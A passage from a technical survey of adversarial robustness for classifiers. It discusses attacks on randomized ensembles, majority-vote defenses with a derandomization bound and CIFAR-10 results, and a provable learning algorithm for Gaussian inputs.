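Pinot and colleagues adapted their attack to the ensemble, since their attacker knows both networks and their probabilities but not which network will be drawn. They recommend averaging the networks' scores and following the gradient of the average. That can fail when the networks are vulnerable in opposite directions. Suppose a data point sits at 0 on a line, the attacker can move it by at most 1, and two equally likely networks have scores 1/2 − x and 1/2 + x, where a positive score is correct. The average score is 1/2 everywhere, so its gradient is zero, the attack doesn't move the point, and the measured accuracy is 1. But moving the point to x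 = 1 fools the first network, so the true accuracy under attack is 1/2.

Dbouk and Shanbhag re-evaluated such ensembles in 2022 with an attack designed for them. They found that earlier tests had greatly overstated the ensembles' robustness, and that the ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. This doesn't contradict the theory, because an ordinarily trained second network is a very weak member, and adding it helps only if the matching penny gap is large enough to offset that weakness.

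More recently, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studied majority votes among models from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that perform about equally well. It assumes that an attack fools each model with probability below 1/2, independently of the others, though it also covers weakly correlated failures. With eleven independent models that each fail 30% of the time, the majority fails about 8% of the time. But the theorem treats the attack as fixed. An attacker who knows all eleven models searches for a single change to the input that fools six of them, so the failures are no longer independent.

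### Fixing the random draws in advance

A majority vote can also replace the randomness in a single classifier, which is how *Distributional Adversarial Loss* builds the deterministic classifier mentioned earlier. The system draws t values of the classifier's random quantity (such as noise or a filter) once, keeps them, and labels every input by majority vote over the t resulting classifiers. An attacker then gains nothing from repeated attempts, and the defense doesn't depend on keeping the drawn values secret.

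The guarantee is for two classes. Let e(x) be the highest error probability that the attacker can force on the original random classifier at the data point x, and let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can choose from. For any γ between 0 and 1/2, take

t = (100 / γ²) · log( |A(x)| / δ ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the stored draws, the adversarial risk of the majority vote is at most

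δ + P( e(x) ≥ 1/2 − γ ).

If the error probability stays below 1/2 − γ after every allowed move, a majority vote of t independent draws is very unlikely to be wrong at any particular point. Summing these small failure probabilities over all points in A(x) gives the bound.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the stored draws, because it covers every point in A(x). The theorem assumes that A(x) is finite, and the number of votes required depends on its size. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million votes. A more careful version of the same calculation still gives over 400,000.

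The majority vote is a hard classifier, so it also loses the advantage of randomising with three or more classes. In the triangle, the optimal soft classifier's error probability under attack is exactly 1/2 at every data point, so every point would count towards the second term of such a bound.

In the paper's experiments, each draw fixed most of the filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18, and a separate network was then fitted around each set of filters. A vote among 11 of these networks was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a vote over 30 fresh draws from a single network:

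| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The theorem doesn't explain this result, since 11 votes are far too few and the networks are trained separately. The robust accuracies are also questionable. AutoAttack is normally harder to resist than PGD, but accuracy here is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Robey and colleagues found robust accuracies of around 45% for the same architecture, data and budget. The attacks may not have been well adapted to a majority vote.

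### Learning with a proof

None of the training methods above comes with a proof that it finds a nearly optimal robust classifier in a reasonable time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives such a proof for a restricted setting with two classes, Euclidean distance, and inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. The labels can be arbitrary.

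Their algorithm competes with all classifiers that have little data near their decision boundary. For a constant B, the class contains every classifier for which an input lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Br, for every r > 0. B is bounded for balls and single half-spaces. It grows like √(log m) for intersections of m half-spaces and like d^{1/4} for general convex sets.

Let opt be the lowest ordinary error rate in this class. For a budget ε and an allowance δ, the algorithm finds a rule with an error rate of at most opt + δ, and the probability that an input lies within ε of its boundary is at most a constant times Bε. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, its running time is

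d^(B²/δ² + B⁴ε²/δ⁴).

An attacker succeeds only if the rule is already wrong or the input is close to the boundary. Setting δ = Bε therefore gives an adversarial risk of at most opt plus a constant times Bε, in time d^(1/ε²).

The algorithm uses the relaxation from hard to soft classifiers. It fits a polynomial P to the labels, then draws a cut-off t from [0, 1] and answers 1 where P(x) ≥ t. The attacker can change the answer at x only if t falls between the lowest and highest values of P in the ball around x, so it is enough to find an accurate polynomial that varies little within most balls.

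Computing those lowest and highest values is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues avoid it by fitting a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable and requiring, approximately, that

‖∇_x Q(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

If this holds exactly, then along the straight line from (x + v, 0) to (x, ε), where v has length at most ε, the change in a raises Q at least as fast as the change in x can lower it, so Q(x, ε) is at least Q(x + v, 0). Similarly, Q(x, −ε) is at most Q(x + v, 0). The difference Q(x, ε) − Q(x, −ε) therefore bounds how much Q(·, 0) varies within distance ε of x, and the algorithm can keep the average difference small without searching for attacks. The constraint is convex in the coefficients of Q, so the fitting problem is convex too. Because the constraint holds only approximately, the algorithm smooths Q before applying the cut-off.

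When Bε is at most about δ, the running time nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms, even those that ignore robustness. It is still far too long for images, since d^(1/ε²) is about 10^349 when d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1. Images are also not Gaussian, and the result does not cover three or more classes. A single random cut-off turns a soft classifier into hard ones without loss only when there are two classes, so a multiclass version would need a different rounding step or have to accept some loss.
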